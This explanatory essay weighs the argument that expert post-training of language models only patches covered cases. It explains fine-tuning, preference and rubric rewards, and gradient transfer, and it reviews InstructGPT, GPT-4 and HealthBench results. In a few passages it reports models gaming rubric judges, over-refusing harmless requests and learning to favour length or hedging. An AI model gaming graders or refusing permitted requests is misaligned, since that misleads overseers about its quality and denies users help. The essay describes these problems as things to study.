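# Expert Human Post-Training and Trust in Language Models on Unanticipated Prompts

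## The argument and the terms it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing and then produces text of its own. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies behind them pay doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and other specialists to write good answers, grade weak ones and correct mistakes, which makes the models more accurate. Some critics argue that if a model answers well because experts corrected it, then it answers well only on the kinds of questions those experts covered. They conclude that nobody should trust it on a question that no expert foresaw, especially when a wrong answer could harm a patient or lose a client's case.

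Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, has made this argument in a series of articles since early 2025. His most compact version is a paragraph in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models* (2025). He writes that models are getting better at factual questions largely because thousands of experts correct their errors, and that the need for so much correction is a reason to distrust the models on prompts the experts did not anticipate. Smith is a senior fellow at the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which owns Mind Matters and declares a commitment to "human exceptionalism". This is useful context about the outlet but doesn't affect whether the argument holds.

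### The basic terms

A prompt is whatever a user gives the model to respond to, such as a question, an instruction, or a contract with a request to summarize it. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds its answer one token at a time.

Developers train a model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. The critics' argument concerns one part of post-training, expert feedback, which means the answers, grades, corrections and scoring checklists that people with professional knowledge supply. Developers also use the preferences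 of non-specialists and automatic checks, such as running code to see whether it works.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers call this sampling. They can set the randomness to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but commercial services may still return varying answers, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

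A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Errors such as misspellings, or bad advice that contains no false statement, are not hallucinations.

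### The argument in six steps

1. Base models make many factual errors.
2. Much of the later gain in accuracy comes from expert correction.
3. A correction fixes little beyond the cases it covers.
4. Users will ask things that nobody covered.
5. Models will therefore fail on some of those prompts, at an unknown rate and without warning.
6. Where errors are costly, people should therefore not rely on a model's answers unchecked.

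All of these steps appear in Smith's articles, though he does not number them this way. In *Intelligence Requires More Than Following Instructions* (Mind Matters, March 2025), he described thousands of people working to "patch up known mistakes". He granted that their work makes models more accurate, but objected that they cannot anticipate every situation in which someone will want a recommendation or a decision. Trainers also cannot know in advance which facts will matter when the decision is made. Smith's example is a litigant who must choose between a settlement offer and a trial.

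His September version, *A Realistic Direction for Artificial General Intelligence Today*, appeared in Mind Matters a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Smith grants that an army of trainers can fix billions of blunders, but he makes three claims: (a) following instructions without understanding them is not a sign of intelligence, (b) "the trainers cannot anticipate every future blunder that LLMs will make", and (c) big decisions often rest on subjective probabilities, which depend on the details of the case and which a model cannot supply. He repeated nearly the same list in *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, published in Mind Matters in January 2026. Only (b) is among the six steps. Claim (c) describes a different limit, since it could apply to a prompt that every trainer had foreseen.

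The electrical engineer Robert Marks makes a plainer version of the argument in *Verify, Then Trust*, published by Mind Matters in October 2025. He pictures programmers behind a curtain who gather users' input and put Band-Aids on the faults it reveals. As a system's complexity grows linearly, he argues, the number of ways it can respond grows exponentially, and the number of wrong responses grows too. He suspects that there will never be enough Band-Aids, so his title reverses the old advice to trust but verify. By the same reasoning, he is content to ride in a driverless taxi, because he considers its software simple enough for people to vet.

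Marks's evidence for the Band-Aids is that models now correctly answer certain questions they once failed. This shows that the models improved, but not what caused the improvement. Also, a huge number of possible responses does not by itself imply many wrong ones. A program that multiplies whole numbers uses one rule to handle more inputs than anyone could check. The question is whether training gives language models anything like such rules, or only a long list of fixes.

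Both critics see some value in the experts' work. Marks credits recent models with "giant strides". Smith, in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (2026), calls extensive post-training by experts "a more promising path" than simply making models bigger. He points to TurboTax, a tax program in which a language model writes the text that users read while experts determine the calculations and the questions. Smith would call it useful but not intelligent. However, the language model in TurboTax does not do the part that has to be right. Smith made a similar concession in October 2025, in Mind Matters' *Scaling Up is Not Going to Make Large Language Models Intelligent*, but added that a model remains vulnerable wherever trainers have not given it suitable instructions, or cannot.

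### A strong reading and a weak one

Critics can mean either of two claims by this argument. The strong claim is that models succeed only where someone has corrected them. The weak claim is that models are less reliable elsewhere, and that nobody knows how much less.

Smith has endorsed something close to the strong reading at least once. In *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (Mind Matters, 2025), he discusses choosing between two loans. He says he can apply present value to any such question, whereas a model "would have to be trained for each question individually". Trainers might nudge the model to the right answer for particular loans, but he thinks this would not prepare it for subtle variations. Most of his other statements need only the weak reading. A model could handle most unforeseen prompts well even though experts cannot foresee every prompt.

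Kruer (2026) takes a position between these two in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, written after AI systems' success with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that AI laboratories can now teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success. But he holds that models generalize well only within "a small neighborhood" of their training tasks, and that small changes to a familiar task can still make them fail outright. He considers pure mathematics the best case because a theorem's statement already specifies exactly what counts as success. His view changes the question from whether improvement extends beyond the corrected cases to how far it extends.

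The choice of reading matters because the strong reading is much easier to refute with evidence. It would be false if models succeeded broadly on kinds of prompts that no one corrected. The weak reading can survive a great deal of success because some gap nearly always remains, so a critic who falls back on it should estimate the gap's size. Step 6, the advice not to rely on unchecked answers, requires only the weak reading.

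Both readings are separate from the claim that models do not understand what they write, though Smith usually combines them with it. His March article opens with the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions exactly and writes replies that would convince a native speaker. Smith takes post-training to be more instructions of this kind. Even if he is right, people can rely on a tool that understands nothing, such as the pocket calculator his article mentions, which they use every day for square roots. Human specialists understand their fields and still make mistakes. Smith thinks the lack of understanding explains why corrections fail to spread to new cases, but researchers can measure whether they spread without settling why.

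Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, decline to say whether models have human-like understanding. They argue that sudden gains on particular families of prompts can come from a growing body of human writing about the problem, or from changes that people put in "by hand", without any new general ability to reason. They add that this does not prevent people from using the models as tools.

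### Evidence that would bear on each step

For step 1, the claim about base models, there is theory as well as testing. Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with an easier job, sorting candidate answers into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting in a crude way: count an answer as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors. Their bound for a base model is

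err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_sort is the share of statements it misclassifies when sorting an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that would look plausible. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right; ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small. With birthdays, for example, each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the text helps a model sort dates it has not seen. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper shows that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about a fifth wrong.

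This result covers only base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a table of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can therefore reduce errors either by improving the answers or by getting the model to abstain. Abstention could matter a lot for the rest of the argument, because a model that has learned to abstain might also do so on new prompts that its knowledge doesn't cover.

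Step 2 is the claim that the experts produced much of the later gain. The general trend of improvement is not in much doubt. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same assessment, describes a growing emphasis on post-training as a source of improvement. But post-training includes automatic checks as well as expert feedback, and developers also change the pre-training text and the size of the model. Collins and Thorne offer another possible explanation, that people have written more about the problem. Training one base model with and without expert feedback, with everything else the same, would show how much the experts contributed.

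The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that a correction fixes little beyond the cases it covers. Such a correction is a patch in the strict sense, while improvement on prompts outside the corrective training data is transfer. Researchers can test for transfer by correcting a model on one set of prompts and measuring the change on others, some similar to that set and some very different. Outsiders usually have only the finished product, so they see it answer one question correctly and then fail a variant. This is a poor test unless they repeat it many times, because sampling can produce different answers to the same question. Smith asked GPT-5 four times how many siblings George Washington had and got 7, 8, 9 and 12; only 9 is correct. He also suspected that Google had trained its Gemini model on one of his test questions, until the model began giving wrong answers to the original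 question too. In his January 2026 article, he changed his mind about what the experiment showed.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 4, that users will ask things nobody covered, but "covered" has two possible meanings, and the argument must use the same one in steps 3 and 4. If it means that an expert saw the exact wording, nearly every prompt is uncovered, and models routinely answer such prompts correctly. If it means that the expert feedback or the tests before release included prompts of that kind, far fewer prompts are uncovered, but the danger is more serious. Comparing records of real use with the contents of the training and test sets could show how common unanticipated prompts are in the second sense.

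Step 5 combines two predictions, and one could be true without the other. The first is that the failure rate on unanticipated prompts is unknown. The relevant evidence is whether results on tested prompts forecast results on new kinds. The second is that failures come without warning, which is a matter of calibration and abstention. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. So training that raises accuracy can also make a model's confidence a less reliable warning of error. A model whose confidence fell reliably on unfamiliar prompts would refute the second prediction, even if it still made errors on them.

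Everyday experience is a weaker guide. *the bias still making some experts underestimate llms*, a software engineer's 2026 forum post, cites the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who describes models going "dumb" as soon as his work leaves the training distribution, the range of material they were trained on. The engineer used to agree and now seldom finds work where this happens, but still sees models fail at one task after doing an extremely similar one well.

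Step 6 turns a prediction into advice, so it depends on how much harm errors do as well as how often they occur. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Under this rule, answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, that chance must exceed 90%; at ninety-nine times, it must exceed 99%. Someone with a new kind of question does not know the chance, so they cannot tell whether it is high enough. The decision also depends on whether the person checking the answer can catch an error without too much effort or expense, and on the error rate of whatever the user would consult instead. Smith's list of fields where models are too unreliable, in Mind Matters (2025), ranges from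 medical and legal advice to athletic and political advice, and the harm from a mistake and the ease of catching one probably differ across these fields.

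## How expert feedback changes a model's answers

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a model whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The model replies that a normal dose is fine. This is wrong because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and doctors usually suggest acetaminophen instead. A pharmacist who reviews the exchange can correct the model in several ways, and the choice affects how the model answers later questions about drugs the pharmacist never considered.

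The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which together determine the probability of every possible next token. So the pharmacist cannot find the bad sentence inside the model and rewrite it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model has only two possible answers to this prompt, and gives the right one with probability 0.2 and the wrong one with probability 0.8. All the numbers in the warfarin example are invented.

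### Writing the right answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the pharmacist writes a good reply and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Training does this by lowering a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the pharmacist's reply, yₜ is the reply's t-th token, and π is the probability that the model assigns. A reply with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and the loss would fall to 0.43 if the probability rose to 0.65. Software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

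Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training. The main differences are that fine-tuning uses different data and computes the loss only on the tokens of the reply, so the model practises answering questions and not asking them.

This loss contains no information about the old answer, "A normal dose is fine," which becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1. The loss also favors the pharmacist's exact wording, so it makes an equally good reply in other words more likely only indirectly.

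Experts write only some of these examples. According to Lambert, for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Two years later, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million for its Tülu 3 model, most of them written by other language models.

### Comparing two answers

It is often easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one. The pharmacist reads two replies to the warfarin question and picks the one with the warning. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model that they have altered to produce a single score instead of text. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B:

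P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the model scores the warning 1 point below the false reassurance, it gives the pharmacist's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If it scores the warning 1 point above the false reassurance, the loss falls to 0.31.

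The reward model can then score replies that no expert has read. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then used the reward model to score replies to 31,000 prompts in the next stage of training. Lambert notes that OpenAI did not document whether the two sets overlapped. If the reward model gives a low score to a reply that approves of naproxen, a close relative of ibuprofen, for someone on warfarin, the pharmacist's judgment has affected a prompt the pharmacist never saw.

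Reviewers' bad habits can spread in the same way. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the example of reviewers who consistently prefer longer or more polite replies. The model may learn to associate length or hedging with correctness, whether or not the longer replies are better.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. This can go wrong if the model drifts toward strange replies that happen to score well. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the reward model is accurate only for the sort of replies that developers fitted it on. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

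maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the model's replies. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

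In the warfarin example, suppose the right answer has a reward of 1, the wrong answer has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The right answer's weight is 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, and the wrong answer's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The new probability of the right answer is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8), or about 0.65.

It may seem odd that the best solution still gives the wrong answer a third of the time. The penalty is the reason. Leaving the model alone earns an average reward of 0.20 with no penalty. Making the right answer certain earns a reward of 1 but costs about 0.80, which leaves 0.20 again. Stopping at 0.65 leaves 0.41. A smaller β would allow a larger change, but how far the probability rises also depends heavily on where it started:

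| Starting probability of the right answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So this step reweights answers that the model could already give. In practice the limit is tighter than the formula suggests, because training can only reward replies that the model produces. A model with a 20% chance of answering a prompt correctly will produce at least one right answer in 16 attempts 97% of the time. If its chance is 0.01%, it will do so about 0.16% of the time, and the reward model will almost never have a right answer to score. This is one reason developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning.

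Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting from a model's broad knowledge. In their example, a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. The pre-training text may well have contained both official warnings about warfarin and forum posts in which someone took ibuprofen with it and felt fine. If so, the pharmacist's correction made the model more likely to draw on the better source, rather than teaching it a new fact. That source probably covers many drugs that the pharmacist never mentioned. This account is more hopeful than Smith's picture of trainers patching mistakes, but it leaves open whether training a model to favor the better source on ibuprofen also leads it to favor that source on other drugs.

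Lambert calls this the elicitation view of post-training, but he expects it to hold only for lighter post-training, not for the compute-intensive training of the most advanced models.

The formula also has limits. It describes one round of training, and developers run many, so an answer that was too rare to reward at first may become common enough later. Long solutions also have many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts. Training on easier problems that share those steps could therefore help a model often reach a solution that it almost never reached before.

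Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of replies. It is meant to reach the same optimum. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyzes why running it for too long can make even the preferred replies less likely.

### Scoring with a rubric

A comparison records that the pharmacist liked one reply better but not why. A rubric does. One for the warfarin question might have three criteria:

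- **+7** if the reply advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk with warfarin
- **+5** if it suggests acetaminophen or tells the person to check with a pharmacist or doctor
- **−8** if it states or implies that a normal dose of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin

A bad reply that calls a normal dose fine but adds that the person can ask a pharmacist if worried earns 5 − 8 = −3 out of 12 possible points, a score of −0.25. The polite suggestion does not cancel out the dangerous advice. A corrected reply that explains the bleeding risk and suggests acetaminophen earns all 12 points, a score of 1. A curt reply that gives only the warning earns 7 points, a score of 0.58, so training can reward partial improvement.

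OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics like this as a test. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries produced its 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model judges whether a reply meets it. A single conversation can score below zero, as in the warfarin example, although *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the overall average cannot.

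Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into a training signal. Their basic reward is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. They word the pitfalls positively, for example as avoiding misinformation, so that every weight is positive. In this format, the −8 criterion above becomes 8 points for *not* calling the combination safe. The bad reply then scores 5/20 = 0.25 and the corrected one 20/20 = 1, so the numbers change but the order does not. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote 16 replies, a second model scored them, and training favored the better ones. The version that worked best did not use the formula at all. The judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, which avoided the need to choose exact weights.

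Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of these rubrics from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. On HealthBench prompts, these rubrics trained a model about as well as physicians' rubrics did, while rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer did worse. This suggests that the valuable part of the expert's contribution was a good answer, which a model could turn into a checklist. That is not settled, because *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a later benchmark that found a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. The method in *ConRub-Med* has several models write and review criteria so that no single model's mistakes decide the result.

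Most rubrics are written for a single prompt, which seems to support the critics. If nobody wrote a rubric for the naproxen question, the answer isn't scored. Gunjal and colleagues tried using one generic list of criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information, but it did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) has more success with reusable criteria that capture recurring principles of good medical answers. Models trained on them performed competitively with models trained on human-written rubrics for each prompt. A criterion such as "checks for interactions with medicines the person already takes" would apply to thousands of drug combinations, so an expert's correction can itself be a general rule, apart from any generalizing the model does.

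Rubrics also have a weakness, because a model can learn to get high scores from the judge without answering well. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a failure it calls vacuous credit, where the judge awards points for information the reply doesn't contain. For instance, a judge might give the full 7 points to a reply that advises "considering possible interactions" but never mentions bleeding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is named for this kind of problem and tests a different rubric design on medical benchmarks.

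Human experts also do the grading themselves. Contractors at Mercor, which recruited 30,000 of them in 2025, use detailed rubrics to grade tasks such as drafting a legal brief (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*).

### Automatic checks and feedback from other models

Software can grade some answers without a judge. It can run a program against a set of tests, or check the final answer to a math problem against a known solution. Such a check provides a verifiable reward, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. Someone must still supply the tests or the solution, but the software can then grade any number of attempts. *How models are made*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives this as the reason coding improved fastest.

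In medicine, an automatic check works for a multiple-choice exam or a dose calculation, but works badly for the warfarin question as a patient would ask it. Software could look for the word "no", but it could not tell whether the explanation was correct or whether the reply suggested a safe alternative. Automatic checks also normally cover only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right option through bad reasoning gets full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews attempts to combine these checks with a rubric that penalizes faulty steps. In one study it covers, the combination worked better than either alone.

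Verifiable rewards complicate step 2 of the critics' argument, that experts produce much of the gain in accuracy. When a model improves by attempting thousands of problems that software grades, no expert corrects its answers. This kind of training has also grown quickly. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek used only about 5% of its computing on post-training for R1, the model that popularized the method, and reports that the amounts have risen dramatically since. Kruer's concession that laboratories can teach almost any task with a clear measure of success applies much more to this method than to expert feedback.

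Developers also replace human reviewers with language models. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to revise replies and to choose the better of two replies. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the constitution as a general standard and a rubric as the application of that standard to a particular prompt.

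Feedback from models is attractive mainly because it costs less. Lambert estimates that one comparison costs a dollar or more from a person, sometimes over ten, and less than a cent from a model. His rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisier but less biased. Ten pharmacists will make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A judge model that has learned the false claim about ibuprofen will approve the wrong answer nearly every time, and training will then reinforce that answer. Lambert cites research that favors sending difficult cases to people and the rest to models.

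### Why a correction is not a stored reply

All the methods above change the model's weights. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so correcting one answer can also change others. How much another answer changes depends on how similarly the two answers rely on the weights.

This idea has a precise form. Let g be the gradient of log π(y | x), where y is the right answer to the warfarin prompt x. The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, and each number gives the rate at which the answer's log-probability rises as that weight increases. One step of supervised fine-tuning adds ηg to the weights, where η is a small step size. Now take any other prompt x′ and any answer y′ to it, with gradient g′. To first order, which means ignoring terms in η² and higher, the step changes that answer's log-probability by

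Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η (g′ · g)

The dot product g′ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A toy model with three weights and a step size of 0.1 shows what can happen. (The step is unrealistically large, to make the effects visible.)

| Question and correct answer | Gradient | Dot product with g | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen while on warfarin? No. | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | +0.5 |
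| Naproxen while on warfarin? No. | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | +0.4 |
| Capital of France? Paris. | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Ibuprofen for a healthy adult on no other medicines? Yes. | (−2, 1, 1) | −3 | −0.3 |

The correction helps with naproxen even though nobody mentioned it, and would raise an answer's probability from 0.20 to about 0.30. It has no effect on the geography question. It makes the model worse on the last question, where the probability of a correct answer would fall from 0.80 to about 0.59. Transfer therefore varies in degree and can be helpful, absent or harmful. A pure patch would have a dot product near zero with every prompt beyond those it was made for. The strong reading of the critics' argument implies that nearly all corrections are pure patches. The mathematics allows this but gives no reason to expect it.

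Ren derives this result and splits it into parts. One measures how similarly the two prompts act on the weights. Another measures the gap between the model's current prediction and the target, so an example the model already gets right changes almost nothing. The same approach covers reinforcement learning, where a step combines many such gradients, adding those for replies that scored well and subtracting those for replies that scored badly.

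Harmful transfer is a practical problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests like the healthy adult's question above. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that the formula also explains a kind of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with facts that belong in the answer to question B. For example, someone who asks about ibuprofen and an antibiotic might get a warning about bleeding that concerns warfarin.

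Ren argues that the first-order formula works well over one step or a few small ones, and leaves the longer-run effects of the omitted terms to future research. His experiments used language models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested a related approximation on 14 language tasks and found that it often described fine-tuning well when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the relevant products change in size during fine-tuning but keep a very stable directional structure, so their starting values remain a good approximation. This evidence supports the formula as a general description of fine-tuning more than as a way to make precise predictions about a large commercial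 model.

Developers can also use the formula to trace the effect of individual examples. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up the dot products at several saved stages of training to estimate how much one example influenced one later prediction. Using only selected stages saves computation but may make the estimate less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A developer could use this method to estimate whether the warfarin correction helped with naproxen. Outsiders usually cannot, because they don't have the weights. Even the developer needs a particular prompt to test, so the method can't directly estimate an example's influence on prompts that nobody has thought of.

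Only experiments can show how large the dot products are in real models and how often they are negative. The training method seems to matter. Lambert describes experiments in which reinforcement learning carried over to changed rules but supervised fine-tuning did not.

### Fixes outside the weights

The company could also correct the warfarin answer without training the model. UT Austin stresses that only pre-training and post-training change the weights. Prompts, added context and tools affect only a single use of the model unless the software supplies them again.

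One option is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message and the user normally doesn't see. For example, the company might instruct the model to ask about other medicines before recommending a painkiller. Lambert notes that developers use system prompts to patch a model's behavior and to supply information such as the date. The company could also put a rubric in the system prompt. *Health-SCORE* uses its criteria both as a reward during training and as guidance within the prompt.

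Another option is to connect the model to a search engine or a database of drug interactions. The model writes a request, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues its answer. The model still has to be trained when to make a request and how to use the result. Lambert gives the example of a model asked to print π to 50 digits, which can write and run a short program instead of reciting the digits from memory and perhaps getting some wrong.

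The company could also place a filter between the model and the user. If a reply mentioned both warfarin and ibuprofen, the filter might block it or attach a standard warning.

Some of these fixes cover far more than others. A filter that looks for two drug names is a narrow patch and would miss a third drug such as naproxen. A good interaction database covers every pair of drugs in it, including pairs no trainer considered, provided that the model consults it and reads the result correctly. TurboTax's expert-built calculations work on a similar principle.

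System prompts, databases and filters also make it harder to interpret a changed answer. If a critic publishes the warfarin mistake and the model answers correctly a week later, the company may have retrained the model, edited the system prompt, added a database or installed a filter. The user sees the same reply in each case. Asking about naproxen would give a clue, but a correct answer could come from a general change in the weights or from a database lookup. Someone who runs the same model in other software, without the system prompt or the database, might still get the old mistake.

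## How much expert feedback improves accuracy, and which errors remain

Human feedback has roughly halved some kinds of error and barely changed others. It has helped most with replies that repeat popular misconceptions, add invented details to text the user supplied, or respond badly to someone in distress. It has helped much less with obscure facts that the base model never learned. Estimates depend on what a study compares, because successive versions of a product such as ChatGPT usually differ in many ways besides their expert feedback.

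### Early results from InstructGPT and GPT-4

The earliest measurements are cleaner than most later ones, though OpenAI has long since replaced the models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model OpenAI made it from. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies. OpenAI chose the contractors for their judgment about harmful replies and other people's preferences, not for professional knowledge, so the study measures the effect of ordinary, not expert, human feedback.

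On tasks such as summarizing, where a reply should use only the text the user supplied, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its replies and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the researchers say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT tended to withhold answers rather than state falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

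Ouyang and colleagues also argued that the improvement extended beyond the training data. They had good evidence that it extended to other people. The test prompts came from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts, and contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The evidence for other languages and computer code was weaker. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though over 96% of its training data was in English. However, the researchers showed this only through examples and did not measure how often the answers were right, and GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting.

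One of the researchers' comparisons partly supports the critics. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from only tens of thousands of prompts. The kind of training prompts apparently mattered more than the number. Most customers wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming, while the academic collections consisted mainly of tasks that are easy to score.

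OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice questions from 28 exams before and after post-training. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others, but many of the exams were short. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of four questions out of 30. The largest test, a 1,080-question self-assessment for physicians, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, or about 35 questions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pre-training.

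On TruthfulQA, by contrast, post-training produced a large improvement over the base model, which had done only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5. For example, the finished model rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. It still missed a question about a guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor, choosing Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had appeared in the post-training data, so memorized answers may account for part of the gain.

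The two results are consistent with the elicitation view, which holds that post-training mostly selects from what a base model already contains. Pre-training text contains many copies of the wrong answer to a question about a popular misconception, so post-training has more to correct there than on an exam, where the right answer is often also the one that best fits the text. But the comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so the exam and TruthfulQA figures don't measure what outside experts contributed. More than 50 of them worked on the model, mostly to probe for dangerous abilities.

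### Medical feedback since 2025

The most detailed recent figures come from HealthBench, a test OpenAI built from physician-written rubrics with about 48,000 scoring criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and instruction-following, so a HealthBench score only partly measures factual accuracy. The language model that does the grading agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The Decoder notes that doctors could still improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors who wrote answers without a model scored lowest.

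In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder version, HealthBench Professional, along with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists the scores:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 by itself | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
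| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

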